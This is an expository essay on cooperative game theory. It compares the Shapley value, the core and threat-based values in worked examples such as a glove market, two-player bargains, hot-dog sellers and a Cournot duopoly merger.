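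Players 2 and 3 could stop competing and agree to sell only together. Player 1 would then face a single seller, and if the two sides split the gain of 1 equally, players 2 and 3 would get 1/4 each. The core gives no weight to this possibility because it depends only on what coalitions can earn by leaving, and two right gloves earn nothing. Shapley describes a similar move in a larger market with one right glove too many. The owners of right gloves could persuade two of their number to withdraw, perhaps for a fee, so that left gloves would be in oversupply instead. He claimed that his formula measures the "coalition potentials" that make such manoeuvres work, though not that it models the manoeuvres themselves. The 1/6 it gives each owner of a right glove does lie between the 0 of open competition and the 1/4 of a successful cartel.

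The core also changes abruptly with the number of gloves on each side. It gives the owners of right gloves nothing when there are eight right gloves and seven left ones, and the whole gain when there are seven right and eight left. The Shapley value gives each owner of a right glove 0.341 in the first market and 0.610 in the second.

There is even a bargaining procedure in which self-interested players arrive at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 on average without any arbitrator. Serrano describes it and credits it to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. In its simplest form, chance picks a player to propose a division. If everybody accepts, the game is over. If anybody refuses, the proposer leaves with nothing and the others start again. Suppose only players 1 and 3 remain. Whoever proposes can keep the whole 1, because the other would earn nothing alone, so each expects 1/2. With all three present,

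- player 1 as proposer offers the others 0 and keeps 1, since without player 1 they earn nothing;
- player 2 as proposer must offer players 1 and 3 the 1/2 that each would expect after player 2 had left, and keeps 0;
- player 3 as proposer must offer players 1 and 2 the same, and keeps 0.

Player 1 averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3, and player 2 averages (0 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/6. These averages depend on the rule that a rejected proposer loses everything. A procedure with open price competition would favour the core.

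The gap between the Shapley value and the core shrinks as a market grows. In markets with two right gloves for every left one, the Shapley value gives each right glove 0.167 with three traders, 0.133 with six, 0.113 with nine and 0.099 with twelve. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, reports a general theorem by Myrna Wooders and William Zame. In superadditive games where no player can add more than some fixed amount, if every player has enough substitutes, the Shapley value is close to the core, meaning that no coalition could gain more than a tiny amount per member by leaving.

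### When there is a core, and when the Shapley value is in it

The core is empty in majority voting but not in the glove market. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 found the general test for whether a game has an empty core. Suppose each player has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions they belong to. A coalition S that meets for a fraction w(S) of the time earns w(S) × v(S), and each player's fractions must add up to 1. The game is balanced if the coalitions' total earnings can never exceed v(N). By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a game with transferable utility has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced.

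If a division x is in the core, each coalition S receives at least v(S), so a timetable earns at most the sum of w(S) times what x gives S. Each player's payoff appears in that sum with a total weight of 1, so the sum is v(N), and no timetable can earn more. The converse relies on the duality theorem of linear programming, which implies that the smallest total that could satisfy every coalition equals the most that any timetable can earn. So if no timetable earns more than v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition.

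To tell whether a superadditive game with three players has an empty core, we need to check only one timetable, the one in which each pair meets half the time. In majority voting it earns 3/2, more than the 1 available, so the core is empty. In the glove market it earns (1 + 1 + 0)/2 = 1, which equals the value of the grand coalition, so the core contains only one division. The Shapley value exists whether or not the core is empty. In the earlier game with pairs worth 90, 80 and 70 and a total of 105, the core is empty, and the Shapley value gives the players 40, 35 and 30.

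In one large class of games nobody has to choose between the two. A game is convex if a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition they join grows:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever S lies inside T and i is outside T.

The glove market fails this test because player 2 adds 1 to player 1 alone but 0 to players 1 and 3 together. Suppose a game passes the test, and the players join one at a time in some order, each receiving what they add. Each member of a coalition S then receives at least what they would have added if only the members of S had joined, in the same order. The amounts they would have added sum to v(S), so S receives at least v(S) and the payments are in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these payments over all orders. Any average of divisions in the core is also in the core, so the Shapley value is too.

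*Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) applies this reasoning to groups that share their risks, and explains it using the Weber set, which contains every division we can get by assigning probabilities to the arrival orders and averaging. The core always lies inside the Weber set. In the glove market, for instance, counting only the two orders in which player 1 arrives last gives the core.

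### The quarrel over additivity

Serrano ranks additivity lowest of the four axioms as a statement about fairness, and sees it mainly as a mathematical convenience. Luce and Raiffa thought it a flaw. Their counterexample can be restated with gloves. Suppose player 1 owns two left gloves, while players 2 and 3 still own one right glove each. Each coalition's value is then the sum of its values in two separate deals, e₁₂ and e₁₃. By additivity, players 2 and 3 get 1/2 each and player 1 gets 1.

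Luce and Raiffa objected that players 2 and 3 can join forces in the combined game and hold player 1 to nothing, a move that makes no sense in either deal alone. The two sides then bargain over a gain of 2. If the two sides split it equally, player 1 gets 1 and players 2 and 3 get 1/2 each, as under the Shapley value. If the three players split it equally, each gets 2/3.

Luce and Raiffa answered those who prefer the split by sides with another example, the game e₁₂ + e₁₂₃. Players 1 and 2 can earn 1 by themselves, and player 3 adds another 1. Splitting the extra 1 equally between the pair and player 3 gives 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2. The Shapley value splits it by heads, which gives 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3. Neither principle therefore agrees with the Shapley value in both games, and Luce and Raiffa concluded that players should not have to play each of two games as if the other did not exist. They would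 still have used the Shapley value if asked to arbitrate, because they had no better rule.

Hart suggests reading the axiom as a statement about averages. If a coin toss will decide which of two games people play, the value of that prospect is the average of the two games' values. The axiom seems more plausible on this reading because nobody plays both games together. But players who bargain before the toss can form coalitions that would be pointless after it, so the axiom still assumes that the timing of the bargaining makes no difference.

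### Reaching 2/3 without additivity

A better answer is to do without the axiom. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with a condition on contributions called strong monotonicity. As *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states it, a player who adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another should receive at least as much in the first game. It follows that a player who adds the same to every coalition in both games receives the same payoff in both. This weaker condition, marginality, is enough to single out the Shapley value when combined with efficiency and symmetry.

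We can watch this work on the glove market, starting from a smaller piece.

- In −e₁₂₃ all three players are interchangeable and the total is −1, so each receives −1/3.
- In e₁₂ − e₁₂₃ player 3 adds exactly what they add in −e₁₂₃, and so receives −1/3 again. The total is 0 and players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so each of them receives 1/6.
- In the glove market player 2 adds exactly what they add in e₁₂ − e₁₂₃, and so receives 1/6. So does player 3, by symmetry, and 2/3 remains for player 1.

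Young's proof for any number of players follows the same pattern. A player missing from a unanimity piece adds nothing to it, so we can delete that piece without changing their payoff, which leaves a simpler game. The players who belong to every piece are interchangeable, so they receive equal payoffs, and efficiency determines the amount.

Roger Myerson's 1980 axiom of balanced contributions requires that, for any two players i and j, i loses as much if j leaves as j loses if i leaves. If player 2 leaves the glove market, players 1 and 3 split 1 equally, so player 1 drops from 2/3 to 1/2 and loses 1/6. If player 1 leaves, player 2 drops from 1/6 to 0, the same loss. Together with efficiency, the axiom determines the whole division. Given the payoffs in all the smaller games, it fixes the difference between any two players' payoffs, and efficiency fixes the sum of all the payoffs. Here player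 1 must get 1/2 more than player 2, players 2 and 3 must get the same, and the three payoffs must add up to 1.

A later proposal by Hart and Mas-Colell starts from an old idea in economics, that people should receive what the group would lose without them. Applied directly, the idea fails. If one left glove faces one right glove, each owner can claim the whole 1. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore attach a single number P, the potential, to each game, and pay player i the difference between P for the whole group and P for the group without i. The only requirement is that these payments add up to v(N):

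the sum over all players i of [P(N) − P(N∖{i})] = v(N), with P = 0 for no players.

For the glove market, P is 0 for each single player, 1/2 for players 1 and 2, 1/2 for players 1 and 3, and 0 for players 2 and 3. For all three it is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 2/3. Player 1 receives 2/3 − 0 = 2/3, and player 2 receives 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. As Hart stresses, this calculation uses only the game and its subgames, whereas the classical axioms range over a large class of games, most of them irrelevant to the people bargaining. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the classical axioms still determine the value when applied only to the games one can build by adding and subtracting a single game's subgames.

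These results change what a critic has to deny. In the market with two left gloves, a critic might think that 2/3 each is right. Player 2 adds 1 whenever player 1 is present and 0 otherwise, whether or not player 3 is there. Player 2 adds exactly the same in a deal with player 1 alone, so marginality requires the same payoff as in that deal, 1/2. To defend 2/3, the critic must hold that player 2's payoff should depend on player 3 even though player 2's contributions don't. That is a reasonable view for somebody who expects players 2 and 3 to form a cartel. But the dispute is then about whether payoffs should depend only on contributions, and not just about additivity.

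### Axiomatic work since 2025

The uniqueness theorem still holds. Recent papers have mostly weakened one axiom at a time and worked out exactly which rules this allows. The glove market shows how much those rules can differ.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | none |
| Equal split of the surplus | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | null player |
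| Loss from leaving, remainder split equally | 1 | 0 | 0 | null player |
| Halfway between Shapley value and equal division | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | null player |
| Random order, but player 3 always after player 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | symmetry |
| Shapley value adjusted by its squares | 7/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | additivity |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | efficiency |

In *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026) study rules that are efficient, linear (additive, and proportional to the stakes) and symmetric. They consider contracts that fix some players' payoffs and end those players' influence on the rest of the game. A consistent rule then gives everybody else the same as before. The remaining coalition values can be adjusted for the promised payoffs in several ways, and each of three adjustments singles out a different rule. One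 leads to the Shapley value. Another leads to the rule that gives players what they are worth alone and splits the surplus equally. The third leads to the rule that gives players what the group would lose without them and splits the remainder equally, and in the glove market it coincides with the core. With three players, the Shapley value is the midpoint of the other two rules, so the left glove's owner gets 2/3, halfway between 1/3 and 1.

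*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) relaxes the null-player axiom, on the grounds that a society may owe something to members who cannot contribute. A null player receives a fraction ε of an equal share. The other three axioms then leave only one rule, a mixture of the Shapley value with weight 1 − ε and equal division with weight ε. Game theorists have known this family of rules since the 1990s. Feys adds a way to measure how much of a rival rule's departure from the Shapley value is in the direction of equal division. In four-player games the share is about 38% for the equal-surplus rule and about 1% for the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contributions over all coalitions with equal weight and is best known as an index of voting power.

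Symmetry is inconvenient when some players have priority over others. If we replace it with the requirement that a player who never lowers a coalition's value by joining cannot receive a negative payoff, the remaining axioms allow any weighted average over arrival orders. Robert Weber proved this in the 1980s, and *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) builds on it. If player 3 must always arrive after player 2 and the allowed orders are equally likely, player 3's 1/6 goes to player 2 and player 1's share stays the same.

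*ESENSC* (2026), which proposes a faster alternative to the Shapley value for explaining the predictions of statistical models, recalls a characterisation of the Shapley value that uses efficiency, the null-player axiom and differential marginality instead of symmetry and additivity. Differential marginality says that if the difference between what two players add to each coalition containing neither of them is the same in two games, the difference between their payoffs must also be the same. Players 1 and 2 differ in the glove market exactly as they do in e₁₃, where player 1 gets 1/2 and player 2 gets nothing, so player 1 must also get 1/2 more than player 2 in the glove market.

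Dropping additivity and putting nothing in its place does open the door to other rules. *How outside options are incorporated into payoff distributions* (2026) constructs one. It pays player i

φᵢ² + φᵢ × (1 − h / v(N)),

where h is the sum of all the players' squared Shapley values, and it pays the ordinary Shapley value if v(N) is 0. The rule is efficient and symmetric and gives null players nothing, yet it moves the glove owner's share from 2/3 to 7/9. In the market with two left gloves it gives player 1 a total of 1.25, although it gives player 1 only 1/2 in each of the two separate deals.

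Keeping additivity also has a drawback, because a linear and symmetric rule cannot respond to some features of a game. Kiang (2026), in *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players*, works out which features these are for a glove market. Take two left and two right gloves, each with a different owner. The four mixed pairs are worth 1 each, and the two pairs of identical gloves are worth 0. Now change the game so that all six pairs are worth 2/3, the average, and leave every other coalition as it was. The Shapley value gives each player 1/2 in both games, and any other linear and symmetric rule also gives each player the same amount in both. The core does change. In the glove market it includes the division that gives each left-glove owner 1 and each right-glove owner 0, but in the altered game the two right-glove owners could earn 2/3 together and would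 refuse that division.

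## A two-player bargain in which carrying out a threat is costly

In the glove market no coalition could reduce what the others earned, so the cost of making a threat did not arise. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) works through a small bargain in which that cost changes the outcome. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

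| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 gets more from Up than from Down in either column. Without agreements, player 1 would play Up, player 2 would respond with Left, and they would get 1 and 5. If they can sign contracts and pay each other, they can secure the full total of 6, and player 1 can ask for money in return for not playing Down.

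### One strategy to protect, another to hurt

Player 1 can guarantee 1 by playing Up, and can hold player 2 to 0 by playing Down. The maximin values are therefore v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 6. Player 1 adds 1 when arriving first and 6 when arriving second, so player 1's Shapley value is the average, 3.5, and player 2's is the remaining 2.5.

Now suppose that player 1 loses one unit when player 1 plays Down and player 2 plays Left, so that the bottom-left outcome becomes −1, 0. Player 1 can still guarantee 1 with Up and can still hold player 2 to 0 with Down. The three coalition values and the division therefore stay the same, and they would even if the loss were a million units.

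The value v(1) = 1 assumes that player 1 plays Up, while v(2) = 0 assumes that player 1 plays Down. Player 1 cannot do both, yet the Shapley value credits player 1 with both the payoff that Up guarantees and the threat that Down poses to player 2. Playing Down lowers player 1's own payoff, but this cost does not enter any coalition value because player 1 would not choose Down to protect that payoff.

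Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that outside zero-sum games one group's advantage need not be the other's disadvantage, and asked whether their approach disregarded this. Shapley admitted in 1953 that the characteristic function does not distinguish a threat that hurts only its target from one that also hurts whoever makes it. He added that this criticism does not apply to constant-sum games. Kohlberg and Neyman quote both of Shapley's remarks in *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), an earlier version of their study.

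### Nash's variable threats

The mathematician John Nash had already found a way to count the cost. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a solution for two-player games both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation, and Nash (1953), in the journal version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, presented it as an extension of his bargaining theory to situations where threats matter. In the negotiation each player first declares a threat, a strategy that the player must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats together would produce payoffs d₁ and d₂, called the disagreement point. The players then choose the outcome with the largest total, s, and share equally whatever it adds to the disagreement point. Player 1 receives

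d₁ + ½(s − d₁ − d₂) = ½s + ½(d₁ − d₂),

and player 2 receives ½s − ½(d₁ − d₂).

Since s is the same whatever the players threaten, only d₁ − d₂ is left to fight over. A threat that would cost player 1 one unit and player 2 five is worth making, because it moves the difference by 4 in player 1's favour. Player 1 chooses a threat to make the difference large and player 2 chooses one to make it small. This contest is the difference game. For the first version of the bargain, its entries are

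| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | −4 | −2 |
| **Down** | 0 | 0 |

The most player 1 can guarantee in the difference game is 0, by playing Down, so the game's value is 0 and each player gets 3. If playing Down reduces player 1's payoff by one unit, the bottom-left entry becomes −1. Player 2's best threat is then Left, player 1's is still Down, and the value falls to −1. Player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 3.5.

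If the cost of Down is c, player 1 gets 3 − c/2 for any c up to 4. At c = 4, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5, the same as they would get without an agreement. When c is above 4, player 1 does better to threaten Up, so the cost of Down no longer affects the outcome.

The same calculation applies to McKinsey's game, in which player 2 could hold player 1 to 0 only by losing 1,000. The two possible differences are 1,000 and 10, and player 2 prefers the smaller. Player 1 therefore gets all 10, whereas the Shapley value of the maximin list gives each player 5.

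Maximin values can also fail to reflect a player's advantage. Suppose that when the couple choosing between the park and the café miss each other, the one in the park loses 1 and the one in the café loses 2. Each can then guarantee an average of 0, so the Shapley value splits their total of 3 equally. But player 1 can finish one unit ahead of player 2 by going to the park, wherever player 2 goes. The value of the difference game is 1, so the players get 2 and 1.

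### Splitting a game into teamwork and rivalry

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same division by another route. If A and B are the two players' payoff tables, then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

In the first part both players always receive the same amount, so they should pick the cell with the highest payoff. The second part is zero-sum and has a value by von Neumann's theorem. Kalai and Kalai add the two results and call the sum the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They point out that for two players with transferable utility it coincides with Nash's solution and with later solutions by Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten, and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal.

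In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between the airport, where 40 customers want a hot dog, and the beach, where 100 do. If they choose the same place, they split the customers. Seller 1 earns $1 per hot dog and seller 2 earns $2.

| | Seller 2: airport | Seller 2: beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Seller 1: beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The sellers earn the most together, $240, when seller 1 is at the airport and seller 2 is at the beach. An equal split would give each $120. In the zero-sum part, both sellers go to the beach, where seller 1 earns $25 less than their average of $75 and seller 2 earns $25 more. Adjusting the equal split by these amounts gives a coco value of $95 for seller 1 and $145 for seller 2. Under the agreement, seller 2 earns $200 at the beach and pays seller 1 $55.

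### Harsanyi's extension to any number of players

In 1963 Harsanyi, who named the dividends of the previous section, carried Nash's idea over to n players. His procedure was complicated, but Kohlberg and Neyman found a short formula for its result. For each coalition S, let δ(S) be the value of the difference game in which S tries to maximise its own total minus the outsiders' total:

δ(S) = max over x of min over z of [u_S(x, z) − u_{N∖S}(x, z)].

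Here x and z are again the correlated strategies of S and of the outsiders. To find the threat-based value of player i, we average δ(S) over all coalitions of size k that contain i, and then average those results over k = 1, 2, …, n. We get the same number by ordering the players at random and averaging δ over the coalition of i and everyone ahead of i.

The Shapley value has almost the same form. In any order, player i adds v(S) − v(S∖{i}), where S consists of i and the players before i. Now reverse the order. The players who came before i now come after i, so S∖{i} is the complement of the coalition made up of i and i's new predecessors. Every order has a reverse, so averaging over all of them gives

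φᵢ(v) = the average, over all orders, of v(S) − v(N∖S).

The maximin method therefore takes the difference between the values of two separate games, one about S's payoff and one about the outsiders' payoff. The threat-based method replaces that difference with δ(S), the value of a single game.

Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate the formula with a three-player game. Players 1 and 2 each pick X or Y, and player 3 makes no choice. If both pick X, each of the three players gets 2. If both pick Y, each gets 1. If their picks differ, everyone gets 0.

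| Coalition S | v(S) | v(S) − v(N∖S) | δ(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, or player 2 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Player 3 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Players 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 6 |

To find δ(1), for example, note that player 1 trails the other two by 2 if both pick X, by 1 if both pick Y, and by nothing after a mismatch. Player 1 does best to pick X with probability 1/3, which holds the average deficit to 2/3. Player 1's threat-based value is

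⅓ × [−2/3 + ½(2 + 2/3) + 6] = 20/9.

Player 2 also gets 20/9, and player 3 gets ⅓ × [−2 + 2/3 + 6] = 14/9. Players 1 and 2 would receive 2 each without player 3, so player 3 pays each of them 2/9, which Kohlberg and Neyman interpret as an incentive not to mismatch. The Shapley value of the maximin list gives player 3 only 8/9. That list does not count the 4 that the pair would lose by holding player 3 to 0, which would cost player 3 only 2.

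The earlier version of their study applies the method to corruption. An official can approve or block the projects of a large number of people, and each project is worth 1. Suppose a coalition contains the official and a fraction x of the others. If it approves the projects, its payoff exceeds the outsiders' by 2x − 1 per project, and if it blocks them, the difference is 0. The official's share of the total is the average, over x from 0 to 1, of the larger of these two differences, which is 1/4. If two officials must both approve, they collect 5/12 of the total between them, and if either one's approval is enough, they collect 1/12.

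Punishment reduces the bribe. If a single official who blocks the projects faces an expected penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the official's share falls to (1 − c)²/4. A penalty of half the lost output therefore cuts the share from 1/4 to 1/16. The maximin method puts the official's share at 1/2 with or without a penalty, so it cannot help in designing one. It also gives no reason for a low-cost firm to get more than a high-cost rival when the two collude, whereas the threat-based value does give the low-cost firm more.

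In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to apply the formula to games that unfold over time. The first computes each coalition's threat power over the whole future and then averages. The second applies the one-shot formula again at every stage, counting the value of what comes next as part of the payoff. They prove that the two methods always give the same result for two players, and they give a three-player game in which the results differ.

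### A zero-sum game made from any game

The difference game is zero-sum whatever the original game is like. When S receives u_S − u_{N∖S}, the outsiders receive u_{N∖S} − u_S, and the two add up to 0 in every outcome. Von Neumann's theorem therefore applies, and

δ(S) + δ(N∖S) = 0 for every coalition S.

This follows from subtraction alone, so it holds whether or not the original conflict was zero-sum. To find out whether it was, we have to look at the players' own payoffs.

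The numbers δ(S) do not form a characteristic function, because δ(∅) = −δ(N), which is usually not 0. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Games of Threats*, show that versions of Shapley's axioms nevertheless single out one division for any list with this symmetry. We can also convert δ into an ordinary characteristic function by setting

w(S) = ½[v(N) + δ(S)].

Then w(∅) = 0 and w(N) = v(N). The list w is constant-sum because w(S) + w(N∖S) = v(N). Its Shapley value is the threat-based value because w(S) − w(N∖S) = δ(S). For the bargain with a free threat, w is 3 for each player alone and 6 for both together.

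Yet w need not be superadditive. In the three-player game, players 1 and 2 have w = 8/3 each but only 4 together. Either of them alone can threaten a mismatch, in which the threatener loses 2 and the other two players lose 4 in total. If they merge, they lose 4 from the same mismatch and player 3 is the only outsider it hurts. The proof that merging never hurts relied on each group keeping the total it had secured for itself, but w depends on a group's lead over outsiders. When two groups merge, they lose whatever part of that lead they held over each other.

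### The axiom of balanced threats

Kohlberg and Neyman gave the first axiomatic defence of Harsanyi's construction for more than two players. They adapt Shapley's axioms of efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity to strategic games, where additivity concerns two unrelated games that the same people play side by side. They add the axiom of balanced threats, under which every player receives 0 if δ(S) = 0 for every coalition S. The threat-based value is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms.

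The main step of the proof is to cancel the threats in any strategic game G by constructing another game U such that, when the same people play both, every difference game has value 0. The balanced threats axiom then gives each player a total of 0, so by additivity each player's payoff in G is the negative of their payoff in U. The same U works for any two games with the same δ, so a player's payoff depends only on δ. The other axioms determine the payoffs in the simple games from which U is built, much as they do in Shapley's proof.

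If we replace balanced threats with the condition that everybody receives 0 when v(S) = v(N∖S) for every S, the five axioms single out the Shapley value of the maximin list instead. The two methods then differ only in that condition. In the altered park and café game, both players can guarantee themselves the same amount, but player 1 can always stay ahead of player 2. If we subtract 1.5 from every payoff, the best total is 0, and the new condition gives both players 0. Anyone who still wants this equal split must think that equal guarantees matter more than player 1's lead.

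For two players, Kalai and Kalai's axioms include payoff dominance: a player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome should not receive less. The threat-based value can violate this with more players. Suppose player 1 in a four-player game can either give all four players 1, or take a payoff of −1 and leave the other three with 0. Player 1 never has more than anyone else, but the value gives player 1 5/4 and each of the others 11/12. Carrying out the threat would reduce player 1's payoff by 2 and each opponent's by 1. A lone opponent could therefore ignore it, but three opponents together would lose 3, so the threat is effective against them.

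### When both methods agree

In a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to c, hurting the outsiders and helping oneself are the same thing. The outsiders' total is c − u_S, so S's lead is u_S − (c − u_S) = 2u_S − c. A strategy that maximises S's guaranteed total also maximises its guaranteed lead, and

δ(S) = 2v(S) − c.

Since v(N∖S) = c − v(S) in such a game, v(S) − v(N∖S) also equals 2v(S) − c. Both methods therefore average the same numbers and give the same division. In the matching game, δ is −2 for a single player, 2 for a pair and 0 for all three, so each player gets (−2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 0, as before.

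The methods also agree in a pure-exchange economy, where people own goods and each coalition's total depends only on how its own members trade. Each side then maximises its own total, so δ(S) = v(S) − v(N∖S). In the glove market, which is such an economy, δ(1) = 0 − 0 = 0 and δ(12) = δ(13) = δ(123) = 1, so player 1 gets (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, the Shapley value. Kohlberg and Neyman note that the methods stop agreeing once the economy has taxes or voting, because a coalition can then affect what outsiders keep.

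The methods can also agree on a game outside both classes. The hot-dog sellers' payoffs total between $60 and $240. If seller 1 goes to the beach, seller 1 is guaranteed $50 and seller 2 can get at most $100. If seller 2 goes to the beach, seller 2 is guaranteed $100 and seller 1 can get at most $50. The Shapley value and the coco value both give seller 1 $95 and seller 2 $145. Whether the methods agree depends on whether a coalition needs one strategy to protect itself and another to harm its opponents.

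### Maximin against minimax

Maximin has a mirror image. In the maximin value S commits to a strategy and the outsiders respond. The minimax value reverses this, so that the outsiders commit and S responds:

min over z of max over x of u_S(x, z).

The minimax is the lowest total to which the outsiders can hold S. It is at least as large as the maximin, because S never does worse by responding to the outsiders' strategy than by committing first. With transferable utility and mixed strategies the two are equal even when the original game is not constant-sum, because we can define a zero-sum game in which S tries to raise u_S and the outsiders try to lower it. The value v(S) is therefore the same whether it is defined by minimax or maximin.

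Without mixed strategies, the maximin and minimax values can differ. In the matching game, for example, a pair's maximin value is then 0 and its minimax value is 2.

They can also differ when players cannot transfer utility, even if they may randomise. In 1961 Aumann, in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, gave an example in which players 1 and 2 form a coalition with two joint plans and player 3 has two strategies. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 are

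| | Player 3: first | Player 3: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition: first** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Coalition: second** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Suppose the coalition uses its first plan with probability p and player 3 uses the first strategy with probability q. Player 1's expected payoff is p + q − 1 and player 2's is 1 − p − q, so both get at least 0 only if p + q = 1. If the coalition knows q, it can choose p = 1 − q. If it must choose p first, player 3 can always pick a q that leaves one of the two below 0. Aumann calls the coalition β-effective for the payoffs (0, 0) because it can secure them against any strategy of player 3 that it knows in advance. It is not α-effective because no single strategy guarantees them against all of player 3's strategies. If players 1 and 2 could pay each other, the winner would compensate the loser, and their total would be 0 whoever chose first.

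Aumann showed that β-effectiveness is the right concept for endlessly repeated games, in the sense that the β-core contains exactly the payoffs that no coalition can profitably upset in the long run. At first sight, though, he thought α-effectiveness was the more straightforward idea.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

Critics of the threat-based value can object that Down should not count. It gives player 1 nothing, and Up gives at least 1, so if player 2 refused to pay, player 1 would have no selfish reason to play Down. Yet without Down the threat-based value would be 1 and 5, so having Down available is worth 2 to player 1. The difference game does include player 1's loss from playing Down, but this does not remove the problem, because that loss is compared with player 2's loss, whereas someone deciding whether to carry out a threat would compare it with the payoff from backing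 down.

Kohlberg and Neyman reply that the objection applies to games in which players cannot make agreements. They say that when people bargain over a joint outcome, the others cannot ignore such a threat. That is true if player 1 can commit to carrying it out, as Nash assumed, but much less clear otherwise.

Kalai and Kalai give a more interesting defence of the threat-based value. Two neighbours share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both water it or neither does, they get nothing. By symmetry, each should end up with 3. Now suppose player 2's sprinkler breaks, so only player 1 can water the lawn. Either player 1 waters it and the payoffs are 1 and 5, or both players get nothing, much as in the first bargain. If the right answer were now 1 and 5, the neighbour who could not water would be better off than the one who could, and each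 would want to break their own sprinkler first. To prevent this, a rule must never reward a player for losing an option, and the threat-based value meets this condition.

They also point out that player 2 is no more entitled than player 1 to make the final move. Player 2 might walk away, leaving player 1 to water for a payoff of 1. But player 1 might walk away first, after telling a gardener to water only if player 2 pays 4, which would leave player 1 with 5. An arbitrator has to balance these two possible commitments, and giving each player 3 does so.

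I find this persuasive for two neighbours who own the lawn jointly, but Kalai and Kalai admit that it does not apply to every story with the same payoffs. If player 1 owns the lawn and player 2 merely likes the view, a demand for payment looks unfair, and payoffs of 1 and 5 may be more reasonable. Either player may decline the arbitration procedure they propose. It has an equilibrium in which both accept and receive the coco value, and others in which both decline and play as they would have without it.

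In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) study two players who can sign contracts and who interact repeatedly. They conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off bargain. Repetition does not provide an enforcer for the final agreement, however, and Kalai and Kalai warn that when the players are countries choosing between trade, aid and military action, it may be hard to find an arbitrator who can enforce it.

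## Firms that could merge: when a coalition's profit depends on its rivals

Two firms that sell the same product are in a similar position to the players who bargained over Up and Down. Each can ruin the other by flooding the market, but the extra output may be expensive to produce. In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot analysed such firms with a model that is still in use. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and never drops below 0. Firm 1 produces at no cost, and firm 2 pays 0.2 per unit.

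A firm with unit cost c that has the market to itself earns (1 − c − q)q by selling q units. Its best output is (1 − c)/2, which earns (1 − c)²/4, or 0.25 for firm 1 and 0.16 for firm 2. If the firms merge, they will use only firm 1's plant and earn 0.25, which they must divide.

### Three divisions of one monopoly profit

Under the maximin method, the cost difference has no effect. If either firm produces 1 unit, the price is 0 and the other firm can earn nothing. Each firm is therefore worth 0 alone and the two are worth 0.25 together, so the Shapley value gives each firm 0.125. The maximin values leave out the cost of producing that unit, which is 0.2 for firm 2 and 0 for firm 1.

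The difference game, in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, does count it. Firm 1's lead over firm 2 is

(1 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ − (0.8 − q₁ − q₂)q₂ = q₁(1 − q₁) − q₂(0.8 − q₂).

Each firm's output lowers the other's revenue by q₁q₂, so these cross terms cancel when one profit is subtracted from the other. Firm 1 maximises its lead by producing 0.5 and firm 2 minimises it by producing 0.4, whatever the other does. These are the outputs they would choose as monopolists. The value of the game is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so firm 1 gets 0.125 + 0.045 = 0.17 and firm 2 gets 0.08.

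A third possibility is that the firms compete if the talks fail. In a Cournot equilibrium, each firm's output is the best reply to the other's, so q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2 and q₂ = (0.8 − q₁)/2. The solution is q₁ = 0.4 and q₂ = 0.2, at a price of 0.4. Firm 1 earns 0.16 and firm 2 earns 0.04. Merging adds 0.05 to their total profit, and splitting that gain equally raises their profits to 0.185 and 0.065.

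| Method | Payoffs without an agreement | Division of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 and 0 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| Difference game | 0.05 and −0.04 | 0.17 and 0.08 |
| Cournot equilibrium | 0.16 and 0.04 | 0.185 and 0.065 |

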